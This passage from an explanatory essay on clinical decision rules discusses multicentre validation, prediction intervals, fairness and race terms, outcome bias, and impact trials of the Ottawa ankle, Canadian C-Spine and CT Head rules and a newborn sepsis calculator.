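Random splitting would put patients from every hospital into both the training and test data, so a model could do well by learning one hospital's habits. If only one of the five hospitals orders six potassium tests for its sickest patients, a rule about potassium tests would do well on a random split but fail in the other four hospitals. If the model is a rule list, developers can also compare the five versions. A condition that appears in all of them is a safer choice than one that disappears when one hospital is left out.

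The results should include the spread between hospitals as well as the average. A confidence interval describes how precisely researchers know the average, but a hospital that is thinking of adopting the rule wants to know how it will do *there*. A prediction interval answers that question. In a simple version, for k large hospitals, it is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation between hospitals and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of hospitals shrinks (2.78 for five). Suppose the AUCs at five hospitals are 0.84, 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.69. The average is 0.77 and s is 0.057. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.70 to 0.84, but the prediction interval for a sixth hospital runs from about 0.60 to 0.94. Five hospitals are simply too few to say much about the next one.

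Even with more data, the two intervals can differ greatly. Riley and colleagues describe a model for clots in deep veins that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, it predicted 1.02 times as many clots as were observed, which is nearly perfect. But the prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict fewer than half the clots that occur there, or more than twice as many. QRISK2, a British model of heart disease risk, was much steadier. Its average AUC across 364 general practices was 0.83, and the prediction interval for another practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

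All these intervals assume that the next hospital resembles the ones in the data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that leaving out one centre at a time does not guarantee that a model will work in a type of setting that none of the centres represents. For example, good results in five university hospitals are weak evidence that a model will work in a village clinic.

### Can anyone call a rule "validated"?

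Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a model's accuracy must vary too, and any one external validation shows only how the model performed in one place at one time. They also object to the usual standards for passing, such as an AUC above 0.7, which have no scientific basis and ignore calibration. Collins and colleagues similarly think it is arguably misleading to call a model "validated" because someone has done a validation study.

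Taken literally, the claim is too strict. Nobody has proved that any drug will work in every future hospital either, yet doctors reasonably call some drugs effective. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from tens of varied places would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. Cowley and colleagues similarly advise that doctors can be confident in a rule after it has worked in several varied settings, so the disagreement is mostly about the word "validated".

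Their practical advice, which matters more, is that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, then monitor it and update it when calibration worsens. This takes many patients. A hospital where 25 patients a year have the outcome would need four years to reach even the usual minimum of 100, and by then the earliest records might be out of date. Small hospitals will have to pool their data or rely on tests in similar hospitals, and in the meantime check only for large errors.

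### Does the rule work equally well for every group?

A rule that is accurate for a hospital's patients overall can be inaccurate for some groups, such as women, older patients or an ethnic minority, so researchers have to calculate its performance separately in each group. For a rule that clears people, the most useful figures are its sensitivity and the share of cleared patients who turn out to be ill. For a list that states risks, researchers should compare the stated and observed risks on each line. A difference in AUC is harder to interpret, because a group whose members are all of similar age will have a lower AUC even if every stated risk is correct.

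Estimates from small groups are imprecise. Suppose a rule catches 190 of 200 ill patients in the largest group and 19 of 20 in a smaller one. Its sensitivity is 95% in both, but the 95% confidence interval is 91% to 98% in the first group and 75% to almost 100% in the second. So the rule could be missing a quarter of the ill patients in the smaller group without the study revealing it. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" often means only that a group was too small for a difference to show. Conversely, a researcher who compares twenty groups will probably find a difference somewhere by chance.

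Even with unlimited data, a rule usually can't be equal in every respect. Imagine two groups, A and B. In group A 10% are ill, and in group B 2% are. The rule from the 1,000-patient table could treat them equally in either of two ways:

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are ill | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 42% |
| Specificity | 45% | 45% | 96% |
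| Ill among flagged | 16% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Ill among cleared | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

If the error rates are the same in both groups, a flagged patient has a 16% risk in group A but only a 3.4% risk in group B, so a single stated risk must be wrong for at least one of them. To make the risk for flagged patients equal, the rule has to flag far fewer people in group B, and it then misses more than half of those who are ill. The rule can have equal error rates and equal risk for flagged patients only if the illness is equally common in both groups or the rule makes no mistakes.

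For most treatment decisions, equal calibration is the better aim, because it lets a doctor treat two patients with the same risk in the same way. Despite the 42%, a cleared patient in group B is no more likely to be ill than a cleared patient in group A. But calibration alone is not enough. If staff rarely ask patients in group B about their symptoms, perhaps because they don't share a language, the rule will group many ill patients with healthy ones, and its stated risks could still match the observed ones on average. The low sensitivity is then a real fault, which the hospital should fix by hiring interpreters rather than adjusting the rule.

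### Who was in the data

*Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, a 2025 audit by Obra, Singh and colleagues, examined 690 scores and rules on MDCalc, a website many doctors use to calculate them. In the studies behind these instruments, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male. Compared with the American population, White participants were overrepresented and Latino participants underrepresented. The comparison is rough because more than half of the instruments' authors worked outside the United States, and some studies will have had few Latino participants because of where they took place.

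The audit measured who took part but did not test how well the instruments work for each group. A rule about bone tenderness may work well in people who were missing from the original study, but nobody can check this from the study's data. The median study had 853 participants. If 10% belonged to a minority and 10% of those had the illness, the study included eight or nine ill patients from that group, too few to measure how well a rule works for them.

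Thirteen of the 690 instruments use race or ethnicity as an input. The best-known dispute is about formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood test. A formula that many laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, so a result of 18 became 21. American patients generally start to accumulate time on the waiting list for a kidney at 20 or below, so two patients with the same age, sex and blood test could have different places on the list because of their race. Researchers have since published a version without race. They have also removed race from a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally.

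Critics of race terms argue that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for whatever causes the difference. The term may also reflect the effects of past care. If doctors used to turn to surgery sooner for Black women in labour, the records would show fewer successful vaginal births among them. A calculator based on those records would discourage Black women from trying for a vaginal birth, much as the asthma rule would have withheld intensive care from the people who had benefited from it.

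Defenders of race terms reply that outcomes still differ between groups when a formula leaves race out. If the true chance of success is 70% in one group and 60% in another of the same size, a formula that ignores the groups will predict 65% for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Obra and colleagues add that a race term, used correctly, may help correct for differences in data quality. For example, "no family history of cancer" is less reassuring in a group whose relatives had less access to diagnosis.

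Both sides have a point. One is mainly concerned with what causes a difference between groups, and the other with whether the predictions are accurate. A race term that improves calibration is still a poor basis for a decision if it reflects worse treatment. The best solution is to measure what race stands in for and use that instead. Until someone does, developers can at least publish how the rule performs in each group with and without the race term, so that hospitals can see what they would lose with either choice.

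Readability helps in this dispute as well as in complying with the rule against discrimination. Anyone who reads a scoring system can see a race term and argue about it, whereas in a black box, race could affect the result unnoticed, either directly or through a combination of other facts about the patient.

But someone reading a rule can't see bias in the outcome it was trained to predict. Obra and colleagues found 177 instruments whose outcome depended on follow-up after the first visit. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 50 delayed bleeds that only a phone call would reveal. Staff reach 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second, who are poorer and change their numbers more often. If staff record everyone they can't reach as having had no bleed, the records show 45 bleeds in the first group and 30 in the second. A rule learned from these records will underestimate risk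 more in the second group than in the first, yet it will appear accurate when tested on records with the same gap.

The study that produced a Canadian rule for head scans left out patients whom staff could not reach. This avoids recording them as healthy, but it excludes a larger share of poorer patients than of others. With either approach, every condition in the finished rule can look medically sensible. Finding the fault requires reading how the study defined and collected its outcomes, then comparing how many patients it followed in each group.

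## Does using a validated rule improve care?

A rule can be accurate at every hospital that tests it and still fail to improve care. Doctors may already make the decisions it recommends, or they may ignore it. They may apply it to the wrong patients, or order a scan because the result is positive when the rule was designed only to identify people who don't need one. Researchers run impact studies to detect these problems.

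Few rules have had an impact study, which tests whether using the rule improves care. Cowley and colleagues cite an evaluation of 434 primary-care rules, 12 of which had an impact study, and a review of 101 rules for children, none of which had one. A later review found 18 impact studies of primary-care rules, and 10 of the studies reported an improvement in their main outcome. In most impact studies, the main outcome is something doctors do, such as ordering scans, rather than how patients fare.

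### X-rays of ankles

The Ottawa ankle rule has one of the longest records. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compares a university hospital that adopted the rule with a community hospital that did not. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the university hospital and rose by 2% at the community hospital. Among patients without a fracture, those sent home without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, while those who had one spent 116 minutes.

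Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, extended the test to eight Canadian hospitals and 12,777 adults. Ian Stiell, who led the work on the rule, gave a one-hour lecture, and the hospitals got posters and pocket cards. Doctors could still order any X-ray they wanted. The share of patients who were X-rayed fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital.

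The researchers also telephoned patients ten days later. Of 1,301 who had gone home without an X-ray, seven had a fracture. Doctors had applied the rule correctly to only one of the seven. All seven healed. The main weakness is the lack of control hospitals, since X-ray use might have been falling everywhere.

*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France* (Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial at five Paris hospitals, where doctors had been X-raying about 98% of patients with ankle injuries. The rate fell to 79% at the hospitals that introduced the rule and was 99% at the others. At the hospitals using the rule, it rose to 83% once posters were the only reminder left.

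Teaching doctors about the rule is not always enough to reduce X-rays. In a 1999 study, doctors at ten hospitals liked the educational sessions they received, but the share of patients X-rayed went from 73% to 78%, a change that could be due to chance. At five control hospitals, it fell from 75% to 65%. In the 1995 and Paris studies, doctors also had a form to fill in for each patient, which may have mattered more than the lecture. *A multifaceted strategy for implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* describes two emergency departments where doctors either did not use the rule or applied it very unevenly, even though it was well known.

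### Necks and heads

Stiell's group then tested two more rules at 12 Canadian emergency departments. In both trials, they randomized whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has learned a rule cannot forget it when treating patients in the control group.

The Canadian C-Spine Rule is for alert patients who may have broken their neck. It calls for imaging if the patient is 65 or older, had a dangerous kind of accident or has tingling in the limbs. Other patients don't need imaging if they have a reassuring feature, such as having walked since the accident, and can turn their head 45 degrees each way. The Canadian CT Head Rule has seven criteria and applies to adults who lost consciousness, lost their memory or were disoriented after a blow to the head.

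Both trials introduced the rule at six of the hospitals, where the doctors agreed to follow it and had an hour's teaching. To request an image, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the form or give a reason for overriding the rule. The table compares the results with those of the 1995 ankle study.

| | Ankle (1995) | Neck (2009) | Head (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,777 | 11,824 | 4,531 |
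| Share imaged, hospitals with the rule | 82.8% → 60.9% | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Share imaged, control hospitals | none | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Doctors interpreted the rule correctly | 97.1% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Imaged although the rule said no | 4.9% | 2.4% | 15.5% |

(In the last row, the ankle figure is a share of all patients with a completed form. The other two are shares of patients whom doctors sent for imaging with a completed form.)

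*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports that neck imaging fell at all six hospitals that used the rule and rose at all six that did not. The hospitals with the rule happened to start with a higher imaging rate. Chance differences like that tend to shrink over time, but these hospitals ended with a lower rate than the others. The researchers then withdrew the reminders and kept counting for another year without telling the hospitals. The effect lasted, with imaging rates of 53.1% at hospitals with the rule and 61.7% at those without it.

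The investigators found no missed fractures and no patients who came to harm. They had also planned to measure patients' satisfaction, length of stay and costs, but the funding agency cut their budget. The trial is therefore strong evidence that using the rule reduces imaging and reasonable evidence that it is safe, but it did not measure patients' experience.

The head rule did not reduce scanning. The scanning rate rose by 13.3 percentage points at the hospitals that used the rule and by 6.7 at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule identified all 88 important brain injuries among the patients whose forms were complete enough to check.

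### Why did the head rule fail?

Simplicity may help a rule succeed. Stiell and colleagues credit the ankle rule's success partly to its being easy to remember, and doctors rarely misread it. But complexity cannot explain why the neck rule worked and the head rule did not, because doctors misread those two about equally often.

A better explanation is that the head rule had little room to reduce scanning. Earlier research had suggested that it could bring scanning down to about 62%, and the hospitals that adopted it were already at 62.8%. The neck rule had more room, with a predicted minimum of 55.9% and a starting point of 61.7%, and in Paris nearly every patient was getting an X-ray. This explains why head scans did not fall, but not why they rose.

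Doctors were also much more willing to overrule the head rule. They ordered 141 scans against its advice, out of 909 requests with completed forms, compared with 40 out of 1,672 for the neck rule. In interviews afterwards, some said that even trivial bleeding should be recorded. Others said that CT had become the local standard, or that in a crowded department it was quicker to scan patients and send them home than to examine them thoroughly. Many had noticed that doctors faced no consequences for bypassing the rule. Without those 141 scans, the scanning rate would still have been about 67%, higher than before the trial.

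The rest may be due to chance and to the general growth in CT use as scans became easier to get. One hospital with the rule reached a scanning rate of 94%, and one control hospital tripled its rate from 22%. With six hospitals in each group, two unusual ones can change the result considerably.

The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern argues in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023) that the head rule has made emergency care worse. He says that because being 65 or older is one of its criteria, doctors now scan almost every older person who falls, including people who never lost consciousness and to whom the rule does not apply. The researchers counted only patients who qualified for the rule, so scans of other patients cannot explain the trial's result, but the trial could have missed this kind of harm. Morgenstern gives no figures for how often doctors misapply the rule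 in this way.

### Do rules beat doctors?

More broadly, Morgenstern complains that hospitals adopt rules before anyone has tested them properly. He had used a score for HIV risk after a needle injury with many patients before he looked for its origins and found no sign that anyone had derived it from data. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for people who have fainted, had a sensitivity of 96% to 98% in its developers' studies but between 74% and about 90% elsewhere. In one of the later studies it was 89%, but this dropped to 69% without the patients who didn't need a rule because their problem became obvious while they were still in the emergency department.

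He also objects that researchers seldom compare rules with what doctors would have decided anyway. He cites a review of 131 studies of decision aids in a leading emergency medicine journal. Only 15 made this comparison, and the aid did better than the doctors in two of them. In another review, which covered 31 studies and 25 rules, no rule beat doctors on both sensitivity and specificity, and most rules performed about as well as doctors.

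Where rules and doctors differ, it is often only in how they balance missed cases against unnecessary tests. In one comparison, the neck rule had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 44%. Doctors had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 54%, assuming they would clear every patient whose risk they estimated at below 5%. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have an important neck injury. The rule would catch one or two more of them than the doctors and send about 98 more uninjured people for imaging. If the doctors' threshold were 1% instead, they would also have caught more injuries and ordered more imaging. Cowley and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the second review.

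More recent evidence also favours the clinicians, with reservations. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five scores based on vital signs with the urgency category chosen by triage nurses in 361,927 visits to a hospital in Rome. For predicting death or intensive care within 24 hours, the best score had an AUC of 0.875, the nurses' categories had 0.872, and the other four scores did worse. But the nurses had also seen the vital signs. Patients placed in a more urgent category may also reach intensive care sooner, which would make the nurse's choice look more accurate than it was.

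Morgenstern suggests that rules rarely outperform doctors because each rule is a cut-down version of a doctor's judgement. Researchers usually start from the findings that experienced doctors consider important, then discard most of them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a tired doctor with all the right facts can still weigh them badly, while a rule always weighs them the same way. Morgenstern accepts that rules might help when doctors are tired, but wants evidence. He also notes that the ankle rule is now so much a part of doctors' judgement that comparing the two again would partly test the rule against itself.

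People who develop rules accept much of the criticism. Morgenstern's demand that researchers compare rules with judgement before widespread use comes from a 2015 research agenda, whose authors include James Holmes and Nathan Kuppermann, who led the work on the PECARN abdominal rule. The dispute is mostly about what to do with a rule that is accurate but has no good impact study. Developers stress safety. Stiell and colleagues report that the neck rule identified 99.7% of the 380 patients with neck injuries across their studies, with no harm to anyone, and they recommend it for emergency departments throughout most of the developed world. The team behind the head rule also still recommends it, and says researchers should look for better ways to introduce it.

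Cowley and colleagues add that a rule may have uses that counting scans does not measure, such as helping a doctor explain a decision to a patient or defend it in court. One reader replied to Morgenstern that American doctors order far more scans than Canadian doctors, so a rule that changed nothing in Canada might reduce scanning in the United States.

Safety is a weak argument for adopting a rule meant to reduce scans, since the head rule was safe but did not reduce them. Morgenstern is right that a hospital should want an impact study before making such a rule its policy. But requiring every rule to beat experienced doctors is too strict, because one that only matches them could still help a doctor in her first month. His compromise is sensible. When he has already decided to scan a child, he may cancel the scan on the basis of a well-validated rule, but he never uses a rule to decide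 whether to start testing, so the rule cannot add scans.

### A trial in newborn babies

A recent Dutch trial measured what happened to the patients as well as what the doctors did. It concerned early-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that affects at most two in 1,000 newborns, although doctors give antibiotics to many more as a precaution. van der Weijden, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure*, randomly assigned ten hospitals to one of two methods:

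- **The Dutch guideline** lists 23 risk factors as red or ordinary flags. A baby gets antibiotics for one red flag or two ordinary ones.
- **The calculator** is a statistical formula in a phone app. It combines the mother's risk factors with the baby's condition to estimate the baby's own risk, then recommends antibiotics, closer observation or routine care.

Each group had 915 babies with at least one risk factor. Doctors started antibiotics within a day of birth for 7.2% of babies in the calculator group and 26.6% in the guideline group. The researchers also counted babies who needed help with breathing, needed fluids for failing circulation, went to intensive care for sepsis or had a proven infection. At least one of these applied to 7.0% of the calculator group and 14.6% of the guideline group.

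Giving fewer antibiotics seems unlikely to have halved the number of babies with these problems. There were only five hospitals in each group, so the difference may have arisen because some were quicker to give oxygen than others. The safer conclusion is that babies did no worse with the calculator, which is what the researchers set out to test. Among babies given antibiotics, those in the calculator group had them for longer (a median of 5.5 days against 2.1), perhaps because more of them were really ill.

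The more readable rule did worse in this trial. Doctors can count flags by hand, but the flag-counting rule led them to treat almost four times as many babies as the formula did, and they departed from it more often (114 cases against 49). However, the trial compared a formula learned from data with a list from a guideline, so the flag-counting rule may have done worse because of how its flags were chosen, not because it was simple.

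None of the studies described earlier on the stroke list, the five Dutch intensive-care rules or the 2HELPS2B seizure score compared patients' outcomes with and without the model. A French trial of an older rule, the neck rule, began in April 2026. It tests the rule's use before patients reach hospital, and Syfrah (2025) expects the main data in January 2029.

### What to monitor after adoption

A hospital that adopts a rule has to keep checking both the rule and how staff use it. Cowley and colleagues describe two measures for this. Safety is the share of ill patients who get the right test or treatment, and efficiency is the share of well patients who are spared it. These measures equal the rule's sensitivity and specificity only if doctors always follow the rule.

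The invented rule from the 1,000-patient table has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. If doctors scan 90% of the patients it flags and 30% of those it clears, and choose when to override it no better than at random, safety is 87% and efficiency 37%. Both are lower than the rule's own sensitivity and specificity. If doctors are good at spotting the rule's mistakes, both could be higher. A hospital can find out only by recording each override and what happened to the patient.

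Records of overrides can miss cases where doctors bypass the rule. One of the most common errors in the neck trial was calling an accident dangerous when it was not. Stiell and colleagues suspect that some of the misreadings came from doctors who wanted the image anyway. A doctor who ticks the wrong box gets the scan without recording an override. The researchers found the errors because a committee compared the forms with its own reading of the rule. A hospital could do the same for a sample of patients.

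Missed cases are harder to count, because patients whom the rule clears usually go home without a scan. If a hospital checks only its scans, it will find no misses, even if the rule has missed some injuries. In the neck and head trials, researchers also checked for return visits within 30 days and searched the records of neurosurgical centres. Even with this follow-up, a small hospital may see too few misses to learn much. If it sees 20 serious injuries a year and the rule misses 1% of them, it can expect one miss every five years.

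The hospital should also track how many people get tested, not just the percentage. Suppose doctors used to worry about 200 head injuries a month and scanned them all. Triage nurses now apply a rule to all 600 people who have bumped their head, and half meet its criteria for a scan. The share scanned has fallen from 100% to 50%, but the number of scans has risen from 200 to 300. In the neck trial, the number of images fell at the hospitals with the rule even though they saw more patients.

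This kind of spread also changes what a rule's published accuracy means. NEXUS, another rule for neck injuries, would have spared only 13% of patients an X-ray in its main validation study, where all the patients had X-rays because their doctors thought they needed them. Morgenstern estimates that over 90% of his own patients pass the rule, so he is using it on a very different group.

If a rule gives risk estimates, staff should keep checking the calibration of each line. For a yes-or-no rule, they can track how many flagged patients and how many cleared patients turn out to be ill.

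Short rules make much of this checking easier, because a reviewer with the patient's notes can redo the decision in a minute and see which finding was wrong. If the model is a black box, the reviewer can still check the entries but has to rerun the model to learn whether an error affected the result.

But a short rule can start to give different results even if its wording stays the same, because the people who apply it change. When senior and junior doctors applied NEXUS to the same patients, they disagreed about the result 23% of the time, so a change of staff could change who gets an image. Morgenstern has also seen teachers combine NEXUS with the head-turning test from the Canadian rule, creating a new rule that nobody has validated. He adds that trainees often press only on the places listed in the ankle rule. They can then miss a break near the knee that sometimes accompanies an ankle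 injury, and checking whether they followed the rule wouldn't reveal the mistake.
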